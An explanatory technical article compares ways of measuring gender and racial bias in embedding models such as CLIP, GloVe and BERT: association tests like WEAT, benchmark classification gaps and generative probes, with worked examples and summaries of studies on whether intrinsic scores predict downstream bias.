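# Generative probing versus benchmark testing for measuring social bias in embedding models

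## Embedding models, social bias and three ways to measure it

An embedding model, or encoder, converts a word, a passage of text or an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, or vector. Training gives similar items similar vectors, so "surgeon" ends up near "physician" and far from "tractor". Engineers train these models on human writing and photographs, mostly from the web, so the vectors also reflect social associations, such as those between an occupation and one gender.

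Researchers measure this kind of bias in three main ways. Association tests compare distances between vectors. Benchmark tests compare how well a model does a fixed task for different groups of people. Generative probes turn vectors back into pictures or text so that the researcher can see who appears. It is unclear whether the three methods give the same answer, or whether any of them reveals much about the products that companies build on embeddings. Most of the direct evidence concerns gender and race in CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI. There is less evidence on text embedding models.

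### What an embedding is for

The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A vector's position relative to others matters more than any single number in it, which means little to a human reader. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the best-known association test, using a set of word embeddings called GloVe. The set gives each of 2.2 million words one fixed vector of 300 numbers, computed from 840 billion words of web text. Later models such as BERT give a word a different vector in each sentence, and current text embedding models usually give one vector to a whole passage.

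Search is the most familiar use of embeddings. A search engine embeds the query and the documents and returns the documents whose vectors are nearest to the query's, so a search for a PhD student can find a page about a "graduate research assistant". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) gives a hypothetical case in which this causes harm. Two computer scientists have web pages that differ only in the names John and Mary, and the search engine ranks John's higher because the embedding places male names closer to computing terms. Classifiers also take embeddings as input, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion convert the user's prompt into embeddings before generating an image. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an embedding model selects documents and a language model writes an answer from them, so a skew in the selection can affect the answer.

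### How CLIP learns

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet using 500,000 search terms. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Both map their inputs into the same space, so anyone can compare a photograph directly with a sentence.

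Training works on batches. From N images and their N captions one can form N × N pairings, of which N are real. The training procedure raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. For image i with vector Iᵢ, and captions with vectors T₁ to T_N, the quantity to minimise is

−log [ exp(cos(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)/τ) ]

Swapping images and captions in the same expression gives the loss for each caption, and the two average losses are weighted equally. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step involves over a billion pairings. The learned parameter τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The team capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a cosine difference of 0.04 becomes odds of about 55 to 1, so CLIP similarities that look nearly equal can correspond to very different probabilities.

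This objective can teach a model gender associations even though it doesn't refer to gender. Suppose that on the web the word "surgeon" accompanies pictures of men more often than pictures of women. The visible signs of a man then help the model pick the right caption out of 32,768, so training tends to move the embeddings of pictures of men closer to those of captions containing "surgeon".

To classify a picture with CLIP, a user embeds the picture and a caption for each possible label, then picks the label whose caption embedding is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples of the task. CLIP does not generate images itself, so producing an image from a CLIP embedding requires either a decoder, a separately trained model that turns embeddings into images, or inversion, a search for an image whose embedding matches the given one.

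### Skewed pictures and unequal treatment

"Bias" covers several kinds of complaint. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. Such a search gives a distorted picture of who doctors are, while a classifier that recognises male doctors but misses female ones fails the women it misses. The taxonomy in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) classifies the skewed search as representational harm, which includes stereotyping and, at the extreme, the near-disappearance of a group from the results. It divides unequal treatment into allocative harm, which is the loss of jobs, housing or other resources, and quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system works worse for some people than for others.

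These can occur separately. A generator might draw only male surgeons while a classifier using the same embeddings correctly labels every photograph of a female surgeon. So when two bias measures disagree, one of them may be bad, or they may track different harms. The catalogue in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) links counts of who appears in a system's output mainly to representational harm, and links gaps in errors and performance to all the kinds of harm just described.

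Researchers have not always kept track of which harm they were measuring. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them on embeddings. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Embedding papers were especially likely to cite downstream effects, such as biased résumé filtering, as motivation without measuring them. This gap is still the main reason to care whether embedding tests predict downstream effects.

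A skew also has to be measured against a reference. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) defines social bias as the divergence between observed associations and a set of reference associations. The reference might be equal treatment of all groups, the actual make-up of the workforce or the model's training data, and calculation alone can't determine which is right. If 30 percent of surgeons are women, a model that draws surgeons as women 30 percent of the time is unbiased relative to the workforce but biased relative to equal treatment.

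### Association tests

The word embedding association test (WEAT) of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues imitates the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair up concepts. Cosine similarity takes the place of reaction time. The test needs four lists of words: two target lists X and Y of equal size, such as male and female first names, and two attribute lists A and B, such as career words and family words. For any single word w, the association score is its mean similarity to A minus its mean similarity to B:

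s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

The effect size d then compares the two target lists:

d = [ mean over x in X of s(x, A, B) − mean over y in Y of s(y, A, B) ] / [ standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y ]

When male and female names were compared against career and family words, GloVe gave an effect size of d = 1.81, out of a maximum of 2.0. A positive value means that male names lean towards career words more than female names do. To get a p-value, the researcher repeatedly reshuffles the target words into two new lists of equal size and counts how often the new lists produce a larger difference. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that the effect size and p-value don't have the same meaning as in psychology, because the "subjects" of the test are words, not people.

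Often a researcher has just one item to test, such as an occupation. The single-category version, which goes by SC-WEAT or, for embeddings of any kind, SC-EAT, has no second target:

d = [ mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b) ] / [ standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B ]

In this form, the test has had one notable success in matching real-world data. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues scored 50 occupation words by how much closer they were to female words than to male words, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in US labour statistics. Caliskan's *Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics* reports that the single word "scientist" is associated with men, with an effect size of d = 0.80.

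With CLIP, w can be a caption and A and B can be sets of photographs. Take the caption "a photo of a surgeon", three photographs of women who are surgeons (A) and three of men who are surgeons (B), with these invented similarities:

- women: 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, with a mean of 0.24
- men: 0.26, 0.28, 0.30, with a mean of 0.28

The gap is 0.24 − 0.28 = −0.04. The mean of all six is 0.26, and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.0040. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of about 0.028, so d = −0.04/0.028, or about −1.41 before rounding. The minus sign means that the caption lies closer to the men. (Dividing by six instead of five gives −1.55, so two papers can report different values for identical data.)

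This is a very large effect by the usual convention, in which 0.8 counts as large. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so similarities a tenth as far apart would give the same d. The result is also weak evidence, because six photographs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and two of those splits produce a gap as large as this one in the same direction (p = 0.10). *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) requires at least eight items in a group, which allows at least 12,870 splits.

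### The same surgeons in a benchmark test and a generative probe

A benchmark test on the same six photographs needs a task, such as choosing between the captions "a photo of a surgeon" and "a photo of a nurse". Suppose the nurse caption has a similarity of 0.25 to every photograph. CLIP then labels a photograph "surgeon" when its similarity to the surgeon caption exceeds 0.25, which happens for one of the three women and all three men. Accuracy is 33 percent for women and 100 percent for men, a difference of 67 percentage points.

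If the nurse caption's similarity is lowered to 0.21, all six photographs are classified correctly and the difference is zero, but d is still −1.41. The classification result depends on the rival caption, which isn't used to calculate the association score.

Retrieval gives yet another figure. If a user searches the six photographs for "surgeon" and asks for four results, the nearest four show three men and one woman, so women make up 25 percent of the results but half of the pool. *VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) uses a benchmark of pictures of people at work to compare how accurately models match pronouns to images of men and of women, and separately to count the men and women that a gender-neutral search returns. It found that both the direction and the size of the gender bias varied with the task and the model.

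A generative probe uses generated images instead of photographs of surgeons. The researcher takes the embedding of "a photo of a surgeon" and produces, say, 100 images from it or under its guidance. A model called a judge classifier then labels the apparent gender of each person. If it labels 20 as women and 80 as men, the share of women is 20 percent, which is 30 points below parity and 10 points below a workforce that is 30 percent female.

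| Method | What the researcher supplies | What comes out | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association test (SC-EAT) | A caption and photographs of two groups | A standardised distance | d = −1.41 |
| Benchmark test (classification) | Labelled photographs and rival captions | A difference in accuracy | 67 points, or 0 with a weaker rival |
| Generative probe | A caption, a way to make images, a judge | A share of outputs | 20 percent women |

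The six similarities do not determine that 20 percent. A decoder is trained on its own data and may have learned from it how a surgeon tends to look. The result of a search for a matching image can depend on where the search starts. The judge also makes mistakes. If 25 of the pictures show women and the judge labels a fifth of those as men, the count is 20. An association test has fewer components that can affect the result, which is a real advantage when the aim is to draw conclusions about the encoder alone.

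A generative probe has the advantage of breadth, because a generated picture may contain something nobody thought to list, whereas an association test covers only the concepts on its lists. For example, Caliskan reports that in experiments where a model generated images from partial pictures, the women it produced were predominantly sexualised.

A study can use generated images without being a generative probe. For example, a researcher may need portraits that differ in gender but not in pose, lighting or background, and generating them may be easier than photographing them. If the researcher then runs the portraits through CLIP's image encoder and computes a score such as d, the study is an association test with synthetic inputs. The researcher chose the gender mix of the portraits, so it carries no information about bias in the embedding being tested. In a generative probe, the images are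 the output, and researchers measure bias by their gender mix.

### When do two measures agree?

An intrinsic measure uses only the embeddings, while an extrinsic measure uses the behavior of a system built on them. WEAT is clearly intrinsic and the error gap of a hiring tool is clearly extrinsic, but many other measures are harder to classify. Zero-shot classification with CLIP only computes cosine similarities and picks the largest, which seems intrinsic, but people also use CLIP this way in practice. Generated images can be the output of a public image generator or reconstructions that a researcher makes from an embedding in order to inspect it.

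Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures of the same thing agree. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that the measure used for comparison should already have been validated, because agreement can otherwise mislead. Its example is COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and uses arrests as a proxy for crimes. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that use the same proxy, and the correlation would hide the flaw they share. Bommasani and Liang concluded that no earlier bias measure was credible enough for such a comparison, and did not test their own against any.

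Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this worry in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Gender and race scores from a single benchmark resembled each other more than gender scores from different benchmarks did, although one would expect a model to rank similarly on different gender benchmarks if they all measured gender bias. The study tested language models rather than encoders, but two tests of encoders can also agree because they share a design.

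Bias measurements can also disagree, even in sign, when they use the same formula on the same model. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, applied the test of names against career and family words to one version of BERT in three ways. Embedding the words on their own gave d = −0.49, embedding whole sentences gave −0.74, and taking the word's vector from inside the sentence gave +0.67.

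Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure predicts an outcome, and Jacobs and Wallach require that the outcome not already be part of the measure. Across 104 professions, Bommasani and Liang found that WEAT scores had a rank correlation of 0.505 with gender in US census data, while the measure from the 2016 paper on programmers and homemakers had a correlation of only 0.047. WEAT therefore tracks something real. But the choice of outcome matters a great deal, because a census describes a society, and an embedding's match with it doesn't show how a search engine or an image generator will behave when it uses that embedding.

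Bommasani and Liang compared gender associations in the training text of GPT-2, an early language model, with those in the model's internal vectors and in 250,000 samples of text it wrote. The vectors amplified the bias of the training data, but most of that amplification did not appear in the samples. Part of the discrepancy may come from the methods, since they used a trained classifier on the vectors and word counts on the text. If the discrepancy is real, either the internal measure overstated the problem or, as Bommasani and Liang suspect, the bias is dormant and could surface once someone adapts the model to a new task. In the latter case, the generated text understated the problem.

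Embedding tests can agree in direction, ranking or size. Agreement in direction, the weakest kind, means that if d places surgeons nearer to men, women surgeons also suffer more errors and men dominate the generated pictures. Agreement in ranking is stronger and means that the occupations or models with the most extreme d also have the largest error gaps and the most lopsided pictures. A rank correlation can check this even though the units differ. Agreement in size is the hardest to establish because no rule converts a d of −1.41 into percentage points. Someone would have to fit the relation on one set of occupations or models and check whether it holds on another.

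It also matters in practice whether the measure predicts bias in a downstream system that played no part in producing the score. Two methods could agree on all three counts and still fail to predict that bias.

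## Word embeddings: association scores against the errors of trained classifiers

Word embeddings are the simplest place to check whether an association score predicts bias in a finished system. A researcher can train a set of vectors, score it, build a classifier on it and count the classifier's errors. For several years hardly anyone did this. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, counted 34 conference papers since the start of 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version, and knew of no research confirming that a lower score leads to less bias downstream. WEAT began as a way to show that embeddings reproduce the results of a psychological test, but researchers later used it for the much more demanding task of judging whether an embedding was safe to build on.

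### Embeddings made more and less biased on purpose

A correlation needs many embeddings with different amounts of bias, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made them in two ways. The first was to delete sentences from the training text, always less than five percent of it. They deleted some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one about a woman who is a talented housekeeper, to reduce gender bias, or some that go against a stereotype, such as one about a woman who is a talented analyst, to increase it. The second was to move the vectors after training with an algorithm called Attract-Repel, which can pull "she" towards "analyst" and push it away from "housekeeper", or do the reverse. Both methods used lists of 200 to 400 words, which the team built from the WEAT words and their nearest neighbours.

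After each change, the team recomputed WEAT and trained a new task model on the vectors, which were kept fixed during training. One task was coreference resolution, or working out whom a pronoun refers to. Its test set, WinoBias, contains pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun. In one pair, a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" was overwhelmed with clients. A system that does better on the "he" version relies on a stereotype. The other task was hate speech detection in English and Spanish tweets. The team labelled ten thousand English test tweets by hand as targeting men, women or neither, while the Spanish data had labels for abuse of women and of migrants.

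They measured downstream bias as a gap between groups in precision or in recall. Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. Both matter for hate speech detection, since a false alarm censors a harmless tweet and a miss leaves abuse in place. The design used two embedding algorithms (word2vec and fastText), three WEAT tests for English and one for each kind of bias in Spanish. It had 32 combinations in all, each with its own scatterplot.

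### Mostly no relation

None of the 32 plots showed the clear upward slope expected if WEAT were a dependable predictor. Coreference with word2vec came closest, with a moderate, statistically significant positive correlation for both precision and recall. On the same task, fastText produced no significant correlation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect this is because fastText builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. The vector for "childish" depends on "child", "ish" and "ch", so trying to change one word's bias affects other words unpredictably.

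In English hate speech detection, WEAT showed no overall relation to the classifiers' errors, but for recall this was because two trends cancelled out. WEAT and the recall gap rose and fell together when the team adjusted the finished vectors, but moved in opposite directions when it altered the training text. The precision gap also depended on the embedding algorithm, even with the same training tweets. Before any modification, classifiers built on fastText had precision ten points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, while those built on word2vec had precision four points lower.

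In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation under any condition and a moderate negative correlation for precision with fastText. Bias against migrants showed a positive correlation in one narrow condition, which the team attributed to noise, and negative correlations for precision with word2vec. The Spanish results deserve less weight because there were fewer data points, the word lists came from formal writing, and the migrant test relied on first names, which are rare on Twitter because people use handles. The team also had to write a new Spanish WEAT because almost all the nouns for both science and art in the existing translation were grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender have closer vectors whatever they mean.

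Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that nobody should use WEAT to measure progress in removing bias, and that developers should test the application itself. They tested only classification tasks, so their finding concerns unequal errors and does not show whether WEAT could predict who appears in generated text or pictures.

### The 2024 re-analysis with matched words

A low correlation is much less surprising if the two measures concern different stereotypes. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought WinoBias matched WEAT as closely as possible because both use career words. Katô and Miyao (2024) disagreed in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. One of the three WEAT tests concerns a stereotype about school subjects, mathematics versus the arts, while WinoBias concerns occupations such as physician and secretary. Even WEAT's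 career list contains almost no job titles and consists mostly of words like "salary", "office" and "corporation".

They therefore took the words for WEAT from the test data. For WinoBias this was easy: the stereotypically male and female occupations in the dataset became the target lists, and "he" and "him" against "she" and "her" became the attributes. For hate speech they looked for words that were unusually common in tweets with a given label l, using pointwise mutual information:

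PMI(l, w) = log₂ [ P(w given l) / P(w) ]

They dropped words that appeared in fewer than ten tweets and chose words by hand from the 40 highest-scoring candidates. The hateful list for the gender test included "idiot" and "stupid", and the other list included "thanks" and "win". They added a racial comparison between tweets that a language model classed as white-sounding and tweets it classed as African-American-sounding. They used 45 embeddings as data points, more than twice as many as the earlier study.

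The table shows Katô and Miyao's rank correlations between WEAT and the recall gap. The coreference rows use the harder WinoBias sentences, which contain no grammatical clue to the answer.

| Task | Algorithm | Standard WEAT lists | Matched words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | word2vec | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Coreference, gender | fastText | −0.11 to −0.09 | 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | word2vec | −0.15 to −0.08 | 0.33 |
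| Hate speech, gender | fastText | 0.22 to 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Hate speech, race | word2vec | 0.02 to 0.06 | −0.20 |
| Hate speech, race | fastText | 0.03 to 0.08 | −0.13 |

For coreference the change is dramatic. Across all versions of the task the correlations with matched words lie between 0.83 and 0.91, against −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard lists. (The standard lists did badly even with word2vec, so the one encouraging result of the earlier study did not reappear.)

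The correlations for hate speech stayed small, though a weak link may still exist. If embeddings tie men more closely to hateful words, the classifier should flag more tweets about men, which raises recall for them and lowers precision. The same reasoning applies to race, with the signs reversed because of how Katô and Miyao set up the lists. All eight matched-word correlations for precision and recall have the predicted sign, but only one, the 0.33 in the table, is statistically significant. Katô and Miyao guess that the task explains the small correlations, since a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. In WinoBias, by contrast, the system has to link a pronoun to an occupation, and WEAT measures the distance between those two words.

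The coreference result is a little less impressive than it looks, because Katô and Miyao used the matched words, with their nearest neighbours, both to create the biased embeddings and to score them. In effect they moved "physician" and "secretary" relative to "he" and "she", measured those distances, and tested the system on sentences about physicians and secretaries. The high correlation shows that a coreference system responds to these distances, but the correlation might be weaker for embeddings whose biases arose naturally. The two measures also did not reach zero together. An embedding with a WEAT score of 0 still had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a combination of precision and recall, so the WEAT score alone would have concealed a real difference. Matching the words also requires the test data, and anyone who has that data could run the coreference test itself.

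### When training changes the vectors

In these experiments the vectors stayed fixed while the classifier was trained. Language models such as BERT are usually fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, and this changes the vectors too. An association score computed before fine-tuning then describes vectors that the finished system no longer uses.

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. Their association test was CEAT, a form of WEAT for models that give a word a different vector in each sentence. They computed how much each model's scores varied between groups on each measure, then checked whether models with a large variance on one measure also had a large variance on another.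 Few of the correlations were significantly positive. StereoSet, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to others, had no significant positive correlation with either of two measures of stereotyping in generated text.

Matching the words also helped here, though unevenly. When Cao and colleagues replaced CEAT's usual pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, the correlation between gender bias in CEAT and gender differences in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. This supports matching, but it is based on only 12 models, because the other seven were unsuitable for generating text. The same correlation for race stayed at 0.41. The correlation between gender bias in CEAT and the gender gap of a fine-tuned hate speech detector rose only from −0.12 to 0.17.

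The downstream measure can be unstable too. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 complete five prompts a hundred times each, changing only the temperature, which controls how random the output is. When they raised it from 0.5 to 1.0, the share of sentences that a classifier labelled negative rose from 4.6 to 15.6 percent, a change that no score computed from the embeddings could have predicted.

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that intrinsic measures for language models often disagree with one another, depending on the sentence template and which vector the researcher extracts. It also found that these measures do not correlate with unfair allocation downstream. It treated Tan and Celis's approach, which takes a word's vector from inside a sentence, as a partial exception because the approach seemed to track at least some kinds of downstream bias.

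The bias transfer hypothesis holds that bias learned in pre-training carries over to the fine-tuned model. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* and found that reducing bias in the pre-trained model may do little to improve its behaviour after fine-tuning. Curating the fine-tuning data was more promising. But pre-training still mattered, since they also found that simple changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data had no effect on a pre-trained model.

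### A probe instead of a distance

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) reduced bias during fine-tuning and then examined how the vectors had changed. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, for coreference resolution and for predicting a person's occupation from a short biography.

Alongside CEAT, the researchers used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict gender from the model's vectors. A probe's accuracy can be misleading because the probe may memorise its examples. They therefore trained it on growing portions of the data and tested it each time on the rest, so that a probe that learned quickly would score better. The score, called compression, is high when gender is easy to extract from the vectors.

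For occupations, Orgad and colleagues measured downstream bias partly by correlating the share of women in each profession with the gap in how often the classifier recognised women and men who practise it. With ordinary fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.76. Training on a subsample with equal numbers of men and women in every profession lowered it to 0.32, while scrubbing names and gendered words from the biographies lowered it only to 0.70. Compression ranked the two methods in the opposite order, at 4.12 for the ordinary model, 3.57 for the balanced one and 1.70 for the scrubbed one.

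Orgad and colleagues then froze each language model and retrained only its final layer on the original, unbalanced data. The correlation for the balanced model rose from 0.32 back to 0.70, while the correlation for the scrubbed model went from 0.70 to 0.71. Balancing the data had mostly changed the final layer and left gender easy to read from the vectors beneath it. Anyone who reused those vectors for another task could have unknowingly brought the bias back. In this case the probe was a better indicator of that risk than the error gap, which was misleading.

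CEAT detected none of this. Its scores for the fine-tuned occupation models ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, and none differed significantly from the ordinary model's score. For coreference, compression explained 82 percent of the variation in the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences (R² = 0.821), while CEAT explained 25 percent. After retraining, compression explained 71 percent and CEAT less than 1 percent. For occupations, compression explained only 5 percent of the variation in the correlation described above before retraining and 30 percent after.

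The comparison somewhat favours the probe. Orgad and colleagues computed compression on the same data as the error gaps, while CEAT used general word lists, so part of compression's advantage may come from this closer match in data. Compression also measures whether gender is present in a vector, which doesn't mean that the vector encodes a stereotype. A RoBERTa model with random weights scored 5.61 on the biographies, higher than the ordinary fine-tuned model. Much of that score must come from words like "she" and "he" in the text.

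One of their experiments shows why no measure of this kind can be enough. They left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a classification layer on top of it, using balanced data. The downstream bias fell, although the embeddings were the same as before. An association test or a probe would give these embeddings the same score both times, but the bias of a system built on them depends on the data used to train the last layer.

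### Later models

The models in these studies are now several generations old. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) reviews later work and still concludes that intrinsic and extrinsic measures do not always correlate. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also notes that an intrinsic score can change while downstream behaviour stays the same.

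Evidence in the other direction comes from *Bias after Prompting* (2025), which studied models such as Llama 3 that users adapt by writing a prompt rather than by fine-tuning. It criticised earlier work for using one kind of measure before adaptation and another after it. It used a single measure for both, based on whether a model favours male or female pronouns for an occupation, and found that bias does carry over, although in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 the bias was smaller after prompting for all but two of the occupations. However, this result is about whether a model's pronoun preferences persist, so it doesn't support measures based on distances between vectors.

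*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) comes closer to a modern association test. It compares representations of concepts inside two Gemma 2 models, and the resulting scores correlated positively with every behavioural measure tested. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.77 for two of those measures. These look like rank correlations over only six items, and with six items even 0.77 is not significant at the usual threshold.

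Outsiders often cannot run intrinsic tests on the strongest current models, because companies sell access to the outputs and keep the vectors private. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) therefore left out intrinsic measures when it applied ten bias tests to ten frontier models. All ten tests measured outputs, yet they disagreed about which models were more biased. So the advice to "test the application" does not settle which test to use, and a weak correlation with one extrinsic measure does not always mean the intrinsic measure is flawed. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) studied encoders that people use without fine-tuning, such as CLIP, but it compared their association scores with their zero-shot performance, not with how unequally they treat different groups.

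### What a large effect size can hide

Some of the trouble comes from the effect size d itself, which doesn't change when all the differences in similarity shrink tenfold. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, worked out the extreme case, in which each target list has a single word. If the two words have association scores s₁ and s₂, the standard deviation is half the distance between them, so

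d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

When the test compares only two words, the effect size d is always at its maximum in one direction or the other. Comparing "dog" with "cat" on the attributes "womanly" and "manly" gave a negligible raw difference of 0.001, but d was 2.0. For "door" and "curtain" on "woman" and "man", the raw difference was 71 times as large, and d was again 2.0.

With longer lists the problem is milder but still present. The ML-EAT of Wolfe and colleagues reports raw similarities alongside d. In GloVe, the test of male and female words against career and family words has a raw difference of about 0.16 and d = 1.81. For mathematics and arts against male and female words, the raw difference is about 0.02 and d = 1.05. The second raw difference is about one-eighth of the first, yet both effects count as large by the usual convention.

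Bias scores based on raw similarities can also change with the number of dimensions in an embedding. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, examined the score from the 2016 paper on programmers and homemakers, which averages how strongly occupation words align with a gender direction and does not standardise the result. Among embeddings trained on the same text, those with more dimensions had lower scores. Mirzaev and colleagues don't think the larger embeddings were fairer, because all cosines shrink as dimensions are added, even those between randomly chosen words. The ranking of occupations was fairly stable from 128 dimensions upwards, which suggests that such a score is safer for comparing words within one embedding than for comparing embeddings.

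During training, a classifier can put a large weight on a small difference between vectors, or a weight near zero on a large one. This is probably one reason why neither d nor raw similarity predicts its errors well.

### Different patterns behind one score

A single d also combines four sets of similarities. The ML-EAT separates them in three steps. It first computes the ordinary d, then a separate effect size for each target group, which shows whether that group leans towards one attribute or the other. Finally, it lists the average similarity and standard deviation for each of the four pairings of target group and attribute.

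Wolfe and colleagues found that similar test scores can reflect quite different associations. In GloVe, comparing musical instruments with weapons, using pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, gives d = 1.53, and comparing young people's names with old people's names gives d = 1.21. In the first test, instruments lean towards pleasant words (1.15) and weapons towards unpleasant ones (−0.59), which is how most readers would interpret a large d. In the second, both sets of names lean towards pleasant words, the young names a little more strongly (1.09 against 0.94), so the score of 1.21 does not mean that GloVe associates old people with unpleasantness.

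The career and family test, with its near-maximal 1.81, is lopsided in another way. Its average similarities are:

- male and career, 0.18
- male and family, 0.16
- female and career, 0.09
- female and family, 0.23

The effect size is 0.31 on the male side, which is not significant, and −1.39 on the female side. Nearly all of the result comes from the link between women and family. Someone building a hiring tool might care much more about the weak link between women and careers, but d doesn't show which of the two produced the score. None of the tests of social groups in GloVe had the symmetrical pattern that people usually infer from such scores.

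The same ambiguity affects comparisons over time and between prompts. In embeddings trained on books from successive decades, the score for mathematics and arts fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose back to 1.25 in the 1990s. This rise may not be a revival of the stereotype, because neither subject on its own was significantly associated with a gender in the 1990s. In a CLIP model, placing the attribute words in a prompt changed d for pictures of white and Black people from 1.05 to −1.20. Pictures of both groups leaned towards unpleasant words to a similar degree before and after the change, and only which group leaned more had changed.

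### The choice of words

Researchers can also reverse a result by choosing different words for the same concept. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that "door" is more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". Both results had d = 2.0 and a p-value of 0.0. The p-value means little here because two target words allow only one reshuffle.

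Longer lists make this kind of accident less likely, but there is a further problem with word frequency. Suppose that a word w is equally tied to two attribute words x and y, so that its dot product with each is the same number k. Its cosine similarities then differ by

cos(w, x) − cos(w, y) = (k / |w|) × (1/|x| − 1/|y|)

where the vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. Unless k is zero, this vanishes only when x and y have vectors of the same length. In embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, the length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is. A neutral word can therefore appear biased merely because one attribute word is more frequent than the other. "Man" and "woman" are about equally common, so gender tests mostly escape this, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not.

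Mirzaev and colleagues estimated how much the choice of words affects the 2016 score by recomputing it on random samples from the word lists. Embeddings trained on Reddit's politics forum had a higher average score than those trained on its pictures forum, but the difference was well within the range that word choice alone could produce (p > 0.5). Embeddings trained on the programming forum were more biased than those trained on the politics forum under almost any sample (p < 0.001).

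### Testing the tests

Bommasani and Liang borrowed eight criteria from the social sciences for judging whether a bias measure can be trusted. Two of them, convergent and predictive validity, concern agreement with other measures and with related outcomes. The other four validity criteria are that the measure gives sensible answers in obvious cases, follows from a definition of bias, helps to answer scientific questions and has good effects when people use it. The last two criteria, which concern reliability, are that human annotators agree with one another and that small changes in settings do not change the result.

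Their own measure converts a concept's similarity to each group into shares that add up to 1, then sums the distances between these shares and a set of reference shares. If "scientist" had a similarity of 0.30 to male words and 0.20 to female words (invented numbers), the shares would be 0.6 and 0.4. Compared with equal shares, the bias would be 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the gap between the similarities shrank to a tenth of its size around the same average, the bias would fall to 0.02, whereas d could stay the same because it is divided by the spread of the scores.

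Bommasani and Liang used US labour statistics to test predictive validity in two ways. In the census comparison of professions within a single recent embedding, WEAT's correlation was 0.505, their own measure's was slightly lower at 0.42, and a simpler cosine measure's was highest at 0.633. The second comparison tracked average bias across the professions from decade to decade in embeddings of historical text. Their measure reached 0.83 for gender in this comparison, the simple cosine measure 0.758 and WEAT 0.709.

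Two measures with more theory behind them did badly. Ethayarajh and colleagues had proposed a replacement for WEAT that avoids the frequency problem, but its correlation was only 0.261 across the decades and 0.065 across professions. The other measure had a correlation of −0.648 across the decades, so it tended to fall when gender imbalance in employment rose. Bommasani and Liang traced this to the measure's formula, which adds a concept's similarities to men and to women when it should subtract one from the other.

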